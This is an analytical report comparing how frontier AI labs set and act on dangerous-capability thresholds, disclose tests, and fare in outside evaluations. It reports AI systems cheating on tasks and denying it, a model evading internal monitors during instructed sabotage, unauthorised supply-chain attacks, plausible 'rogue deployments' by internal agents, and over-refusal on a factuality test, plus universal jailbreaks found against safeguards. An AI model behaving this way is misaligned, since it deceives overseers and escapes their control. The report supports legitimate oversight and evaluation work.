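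The rules for a compulsory review are fairly strict. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on its goodwill. They see almost everything, have 30 days to comment publicly, and say whether the redactions were reasonable. The weak point is that Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes a review compulsory. Mowshowitz disputes its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, citing METR's estimate that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and perhaps three times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress, which isn't quite the same as faster research, but the figures are close enough that it matters who decides.

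Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company followed its own procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

The nearest equivalents at other labs are mostly tied to a model release. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes internal safeguards for the model, including encrypted checkpoints, monitors that can alert a human to stop the work, and an alignment test that Astra had to pass before internal use. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro was released with that model. Meta's Safety & Preparedness Reports have the most similar name, but a report on one model's release wouldn't show what happened to the company's safeguards between releases.

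### Audits of what labs disclose

McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for labs to fill in. Labs following the standard report a test's relevance to a real threat, how testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's ability, the human baseline, the results and how the lab interpreted those results. The standard measures whether readers have enough detail to judge a test, so a lab could meet it in full by honestly describing a poor test.

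By that standard, OpenAI's account of the virology questions is good on construction, scoring and baselines. It gives the number of questions, who wrote them, how a model earns credit, how many experts took the test and how refusals change the score. It is weaker on elicitation, because it leaves out the number of attempts and the tools Astra could use. On interpretation, OpenAI gives a threshold for each test but doesn't say what it would have concluded if Astra had passed two of the four. The biggest gap in Anthropic's account of its expert exercise is also in interpretation, because Anthropic doesn't say what result would have meant CB-2.

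*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, covers much more than safety tests. It gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

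IBM scored highest in the index, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored lowest, with 14 each. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle. Yet METR found that IBM had not written a framework for severe risks. A company can be very open about its data and customers without saying whether its models could help make a weapon, so the index is a poor substitute for an audit of dangerous-capability tests.

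### What secrecy can justify

Labs have good reasons to withhold some details, because publishing a working protocol for a pathogen, or a transcript in which a model explains how to make one, could cause the harm that the test is about. But a lab can usually report a dangerous result without publishing the method. OpenAI did this with a SecureBio test on evading biosecurity screening. It disclosed that a version of Astra without refusal training had produced the first answer to get full credit on both criteria, and that experts still doubted whether the answer was practical, but it did not publish the answer.

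Leakage is a reason to keep test questions private, because a model that has seen the answers during training will score too well. OpenAI says its tacit knowledge questions are unpublished, and it built several of its newer tests from unpublished laboratory data. Outsiders therefore can't rerun those tests. Leakage doesn't justify hiding how many questions there were, how testers scored the answers or how many attempts the model got, since none of that would reveal the answers.

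Protecting trade secrets might justify withholding training methods and perhaps the software that testers built around a model. It is a much weaker reason to leave out which checkpoint the testers used or whether its safeguards were on. A rival would learn almost nothing from knowing that a model had five attempts. Labs can protect experts' privacy by withholding their names and still publish how many took part, as OpenAI's card does for panels of 36, 19, 14 and 12.

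None of these reasons applies to the missing cut-off for CB-2. Anthropic says it can't yet tell which results would show that a model had crossed the threshold, so it has no cut-off to disclose. Before the next exercise, it could write down what feasibility score or amount of time saved would change its mind.

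## What labs did when their models reached a threshold

Labs rarely announce that a model has reached one of their thresholds. More often they say they can't rule it out and apply stronger protections anyway. The table lists ten decisions from May 2025 to November 2026. A lab stated outright that a model had crossed a threshold in its framework in only one of them, OpenAI's designation of Astra on September 1, 2026. In four cases the lab thought the model was still below the threshold, and there was no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to cross.

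| Date | Lab and model | Threshold | Evidence cited | Certainty | Response | Announced delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology, lower | Gains in weapons-related knowledge | Could not rule out | ASL-3 protections | None |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber, early alert | Better results on cyber tests | Alert reached, threshold not | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards | None |
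| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Biology, High | Biology tests | Treated as High as a precaution | Live monitoring of biology requests | None |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology, early alert | Technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios | Alert reached, threshold not | Extra safeguards | None |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber, High | Passed all three warning tests | Could not rule out | Monitoring, identity checks for frequent high-risk users | Full API access |
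| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research, lower | Partly subjective assessments | Not crossed, but hard to rule out | Report on sabotage risk | None |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | None for cyber | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Not applicable | Selected partners only | No public release |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Early tests and expert judgement | Could not rule out | Pause in work that fell short of new security rules | Release, length not given |
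| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | New attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system | Reached | Release two days later, with limits | As above |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biology, higher | Expert exercises | Not reached | Release | None |

The last column shows only what labs announced. If a lab quietly delayed a launch by a month, outsiders would have no planned date to compare with the actual one.

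### Acting on doubt

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a weapon. It had not established that the model could do this. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT Agent. It warned about bioweapons risk in June 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, and released ChatGPT Agent with a High rating in July.

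This is a sensible way to use tests that are better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. But it makes the dates in the table hard to interpret, because each one marks when a lab's tests could no longer rule the ability out. The lab's previous model may already have had the ability, or the new model may still have lacked it.

A lab can also change a threshold's requirements shortly before they apply. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote on the standard's security requirements. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the threats the standard covered. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else. Anthropic called the revision minor, and most companies may be unable to stop a skilled and trusted engineer. Still, any account of Anthropic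 meeting its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 should mention that the company had first narrowed the standard's scope.

Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyber in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for biology. Google DeepMind did not conclude that either model had crossed the threshold itself. Through these alerts, outsiders learn which models came close to a threshold, which other labs seldom report.

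### OpenAI's first High rating for cyber

OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released on February 5, 2026, in unusual detail. It had found that past cyberattacks that did severe harm each required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first to pass all three.

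OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without claiming that it was, because it considered a pass on all three of its own tests necessary for High but not sufficient. In simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but the score on the consistency test rose only from 87% to 90%, or about three more successes in 102 attempts (34 challenges with three attempts each). Irregular, an outside security company, also found that the new model couldn't solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios.

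The card also shows how much protection OpenAI considers enough. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a monitor to catch dangerous exchanges, and tracked suspicious accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that it also held back full access through its API, the interface that lets other software run the model at scale. Before release, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that worked on all six dangerous test requests. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, though it needed retries.

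OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. One of its main reasons was that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, which is hard to reconcile with the institute finding one in ten hours. Its other, better reasons were that it expected to detect people who used a jailbreak and to repair weaknesses once they became public. So at OpenAI's High level, the company can release a model despite a known way past one safeguard if it trusts the remaining safeguards.

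### Astra and the training pause

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

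With Astra, OpenAI might have become the first leading lab to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release. Outsiders can't calculate the length of the delay because OpenAI didn't make its original schedule clear.

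The best-known part of the response is a two-week pause in training, but the threshold probably didn't cause it. On August 18, OpenAI presented the pause as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the early results on Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the breach. If the pause had begun by July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the breach, it was over by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI gave no exact dates, so the pause may have overlapped with that conclusion. But in Astra's system card, OpenAI also describes one set of strict controls after the breach and a second set after the conclusion about Astra.

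The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a big one on August 28. The threshold may have had more to do with this longer hold than with the initial pause. But OpenAI's condition for restarting was a safer and more secure training environment, which it would have had reason to want after the breach even if Astra had been a weaker model. Axios reported that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but the serious incident and the possible Critical model came within the same few weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

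OpenAI did publish an estimate for one of the measures, its new monitoring system, which needs roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. The system reads signals inside the model as it writes, and passes anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Another lab could use the estimate to decide whether it has enough computing power to run a similar system.

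### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

The strongest evidence came from long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found new flaws and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

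Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to develop attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described its own successes against two, a browser and an operating system. The designation still looks right, since a model that can develop attacks on these can presumably do the same for other software. But a lab that wanted to avoid the Critical designation could have pointed to the word "many" and to Irregular's results, and rated the model High instead.

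The same wording had already led to the opposite complaint. On July 25, Beatrice Nolan's article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) quoted several people who thought the models behind the Hugging Face breach had met the Critical definition. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but noted that it covers flaws "of all severity levels" and that the ones in the breach might not have been severe enough.

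OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question. On August 7, it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The breach also involved a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI did not name in that post. That model may have crossed a threshold without OpenAI declaring it, or it may have stayed just below it.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI's rule is to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. Between August 7 and September 1, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Then, in a single post, it designated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release, so there was no period in which the rule required a halt.

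OpenAI's conduct was probably consistent with the text of its framework. The framework requires extra safeguards when OpenAI expects a model to reach Critical, and the halt applies once the model reaches it. OpenAI did add the safeguards. But in February it had treated a model as High because it couldn't rule High out. In August, when it couldn't rule Critical out, it waited 25 days before designating the model. The strength of the rule therefore depends on a designation date that OpenAI chooses.

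OpenAI released Astra on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

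The evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI was therefore relying on monitoring as one of its main protections for a model that was harder to monitor. The company argued that Astra was also less likely to misbehave, and the other tests support this.

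### Mythos and the missing threshold

Anthropic had made a similar decision four months earlier, though no rule required it. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners. Its policy had no cyber threshold, because it had removed the unfinished passage on cyber in February. On April 2, Anthropic had added a clarification that it remained free to take measures the policy didn't require, such as pausing development, whenever it thought them appropriate, and it used that freedom to restrict Mythos.

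So a lab doesn't need a written threshold to hold back a dangerous model. Both companies may have acted because tests showed that their models could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and because they would be blamed if someone misused them. If so, OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without a threshold. Nobody can check this, because OpenAI did have one. Comparing the two cases can't settle it either, because they involved different models in different months, and a breach preceded only one of them.

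The threshold did make OpenAI easier to question. Calvin could quote the definition of Critical and ask whether an earlier model had met it, and readers can compare what OpenAI did in August with what it had promised. Anthropic had no equivalent threshold, so it could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without breaking any commitment on cyber. It could also relax its restrictions on a later model without explaining which condition had changed. A written threshold seems to have less effect on whether a lab acts than on whether outsiders can tell that it should have acted.

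The labs' different responses in August don't show that one was safer. Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by Claude.

Anthropic does have written thresholds for biology, but its protections don't closely follow its declarations there either. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The judgement probably changed little about what users could do, because Anthropic had already introduced protections against novel weapons with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently than it had in May 2025, when it acted because it could not rule out that the lower threshold had been reached.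 For CB-2, which has no fixed score, it concluded from mixed evidence that the threshold had not been reached.

### Promises kept and broken

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues studied the older, voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and the average for the promise to protect model weights was 17%. A company with good security may score low on that promise because it doesn't disclose its measures. The study is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises.

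Some lapses are easier to establish. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later, so the public had no test results when they would have been most useful. Anthropic reported several lapses of its own in 2024. Besides the late tests and weak elicitation, it found that its tests in one domain were not designed to provide the safety margin its policy called for to catch a model before it reached a threshold. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal and rewrote the requirement.

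The most detailed dispute is about GPT-5.3-Codex. California's AI safety law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke this law, and OpenAI's reply. Once a model reaches the High level for cyber, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

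The text mostly supports the Midas Project's reading. In the framework's main table, the column of safeguards has no condition about autonomy, and the phrase "in conjunction with" is in the column of risks. A second table does connect safeguards against misalignment with long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's reading some basis. OpenAI conceded in the model's system card that its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber ability was enough by itself. Calvin replied on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

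OpenAI's claim about the model's autonomy was also weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also admitted that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI therefore came close to admitting that it fell short.

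California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. OpenAI's defence is weakest on timing, because it explained what the clause meant in the document that announced the model. For Astra, OpenAI accepted that the model's cyber ability and autonomy together required internal safeguards. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a separate framework for the California law, so a similar complaint about a newer model would have to rely on different wording.

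### What the cases can teach

In all four cases where a lab treated a model as having crossed a threshold, it announced the safeguards at the same time or had already put them in place. This might mean that labs prepare well, or that they declare a crossing only when their safeguards are ready. The public record fits both explanations, because crossings that labs didn't declare would not appear in it.

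Near-crossings would help to distinguish these explanations, but labs publish few of them. One exception came on February 10, 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic said that this was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later it adopted a new policy without that threshold, so it will not record a crossing of it.

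A lab's absence from the table is therefore weak evidence about its models. Meta and xAI have no row, but this may be because their models are less capable, or because the companies test less or disclose less. The table also cannot show whether the safeguards prevented any harm, because it includes no comparable models that crossed a threshold and had no safeguards.

The cases are much better evidence of what a lab can do. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, kept a large run on hold for longer, and still released its strongest model in early September. That makes it harder for its competitors to argue that a leading company could not survive a short pause, though they could still argue that a six-month pause would be different.

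OpenAI's August 7 post is probably the most useful of these announcements, because the company published its doubts before its safeguards were ready. Outsiders could see that some work continued, that the designation took another 25 days, and that the release came two days after that. If OpenAI had waited until September 1 to mention the threshold, outsiders would have seen only a Critical model with its safeguards already in place.

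## Tests run the same way on several labs' models

When each lab picks its own tests, a difference in results may come from the tests rather than the models. An outside evaluator can fix this by giving several labs' models the same tasks and scoring them the same way. A few organisations now do this, but much of their testing measures the models' capabilities rather than how well the labs control them.

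### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tells AI models to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Anterola and colleagues based their proposed cyber threshold on this range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

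OpenAI soon caught up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had found the two models performed similarly. AISI then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in.

| Range | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
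|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the account |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models on The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes the later version of Mythos Preview as a breakthrough, partly because it also completed an industrial range that no model had completed before. But if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap as wide as six successes against three about 37% of the time, and one as wide as six against two about one time in six.

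The test conditions also differed between models. AISI gave Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex got only five attempts at that length, and GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it never got more than 10 million tokens.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy is very unlikely to be due to luck. If Sol had only three attempts and the models were equally good, the chance that Sol would get all three failures in 15 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12 successes would be one in 455. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

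These results overstate what the models could do to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded.

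AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. This is useful outside support, because OpenAI had made that decision mostly on its own evidence. However, all three models tested on Zero Energy are OpenAI's, so the range can't yet show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other labs' models later.

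### What an ability test can contribute

A model that breaks into more networks is more capable, but the result isn't evidence for or against its lab's safety practices. AISI turns the developers' filters off to find out what the model could do without them. For comparing practices, the ranges are more useful for finding labs whose models are about equally capable, so that capability doesn't explain a difference in outcomes.

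In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had roughly the same cyber ability, but Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available with safeguards. With counts of cyber misuse from both companies, an analyst could have compared the two approaches, although the models' users would also have differed.

Ability tests come closer to measuring public risk when a company publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a closed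 lab that restricts a dangerous ability gives defenders about that long to prepare before a similar ability is available in an open model.

### Tests of the safeguards

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested one model from each of four labs in the same way, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to get around its safeguards reliably and obtain help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held.

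This bears much more directly on practice than a cyber range does, because the evaluator is testing a lab's safeguards. The result also fits the outside scores of the frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs whose safeguards held, have the highest framework scores of the four from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. But with only four labs, there is a one-in-six probability of this match occurring by chance.

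Google is much richer than Anthropic or OpenAI, so lack of money probably doesn't explain Gemini's result. That makes it more likely that the labs differ in how much protection they chose to build or how well they built it. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard of defences, each of which at least one developer already uses. It resembles SaferAI's hypothetical framework, which combines the best clause from every company, but it is better evidence of what is feasible because the defences are already in use.

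The security company Gray Swan runs the same tests on many more models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards, for 54 models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon came out a day apart in November 2026, so neither lab had much more time than the other to learn from new attacks. The chance was 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon on chemical weapons, and 2.9% and 6.2% on biological weapons.

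Attackers can try more than once, though. If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, because a method that has worked once will often work again, but the calculation shows that even the lower success rate gives limited protection by itself. Protection then depends largely on whether the company notices the failed attempts and suspends the account, which a single-attempt rate can't measure.

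Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so Gray Swan may have a conflict of interest when it tests OpenAI's models. Gray Swan publishes its methods and an independence policy. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from fully rerunning the tests.

Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst on the tracker. This is probably partly because publishing the weights lets people run a model without the lab's classifiers.

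A model could get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks. It's a better measure for most users, but it has a different purpose from FAR.AI's. A company might reasonably accept more mistaken refusals from a model that could help build a weapon, and the index would lower that model's score for them.

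The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got a much less reassuring result when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. It bypassed the safeguards of all four and obtained what it considered feasible attack plans from each in under 12 hours. GAO released its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, to the public in November.

GAO's and FAR.AI's results can both be true. GAO tested in the spring and asked about a homemade bomb and attacks on the electrical grid. FAR.AI published in July and asked about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which the labs' frameworks concentrate on. A model that is well protected against requests about pathogens could still be poorly protected against requests about explosives.

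GAO's design also prevents readers from comparing the companies. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to the bomb task and two to the grid task, then labelled them A to D, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. Readers of the public summary can't tell which platform produced which plan, and even with the names they could compare only two platforms on each task. The design was a good way to test whether the problem is widespread, and GAO found that it is.

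### Tests of how models behave

According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A model that cheats can get credit for an ability it doesn't have, which is another reason for evaluators to read the transcripts. But checking only whether a model ever cheats doesn't reveal differences between labs if every model does.

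Rates are more informative. Gray Swan runs AI agents through 25 ordinary scenarios and records how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen six days apart, and they cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs respectively. Both OpenAI models cheated less than both Google DeepMind models, so the difference may well be partly due to how the companies train their models. But the gap between the two Gemini models is larger than the gap between Neon and Astra, so someone who judged Google DeepMind by only one of its models would get a very different impression depending on which one they picked.

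Two evaluators can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than its predecessor. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results could be right, because the scenarios differed. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of attack without learning to stay within its instructions in general.

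In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. The companies had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, and all those models are now obsolete, but the exercise showed that two competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results.

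In the exchange, a lab's models may also have had an advantage on tests the lab had used while developing them, because it had probably fixed some of the problems those tests find. Outside evaluators can only partly avoid this, since the same can happen with any well-known test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks mean that a model is well behaved or that training has taught it to do well on those benchmarks. Using the same test for every lab doesn't solve this, because some labs may have trained for it more than others.

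### METR's work inside the companies

Someone who tests only public models cannot see practices such as how a company monitors its internal agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, but none had the right to approve the public report as a whole.

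METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It based this on evidence including benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's infrastructure, and incidents companies reported privately.

METR's study has come closer than any other to the comparison that outsiders need. METR looked at four companies in the same month, using internal models and information about practices as well as abilities. But it reported its main conclusion for all four companies together and tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies". METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the companies' monitoring systems as "of variable quality". If some of that variation was between companies, METR has seen a difference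 in practice that could be compared with later incidents, but readers can't tell from the pooled conclusion which company had the better monitors.

Pooling also makes the conclusion harder to interpret. A statement that agents at these companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment might apply equally to all four, or mostly reflect the one with the weakest controls. Because readers can't tell which, companies get no public credit for good monitoring and no public pressure to improve bad monitoring.

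METR had practical reasons for this. It depends on good relationships with the companies and admits that this affected the design and some of its judgement calls. It let participants leave silently before approving the release of any of their information, so the public can't know whether a fifth company took part and left, perhaps because the findings were bad. Fewer companies might have joined without that option, but the four that remained may not be typical even of those that started.

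The second exercise covered only Anthropic, so it couldn't compare companies' practices. METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

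When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So an estimate of one lab's pace of progress on a common scale can depend on how much other labs tune their models to benchmarks.

METR got deeper access in the second exercise but could publish less of the evidence. In the first, companies redacted nothing that METR considered important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions noted in the report. In the second, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and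 capabilities. That figure would have been especially useful for comparing labs because it measures the resources a lab puts into safety rather than how much it writes about it.

METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who sees the private evidence can therefore check claims that a reader of the public report can't, though readers then have to trust the outsider's judgement.

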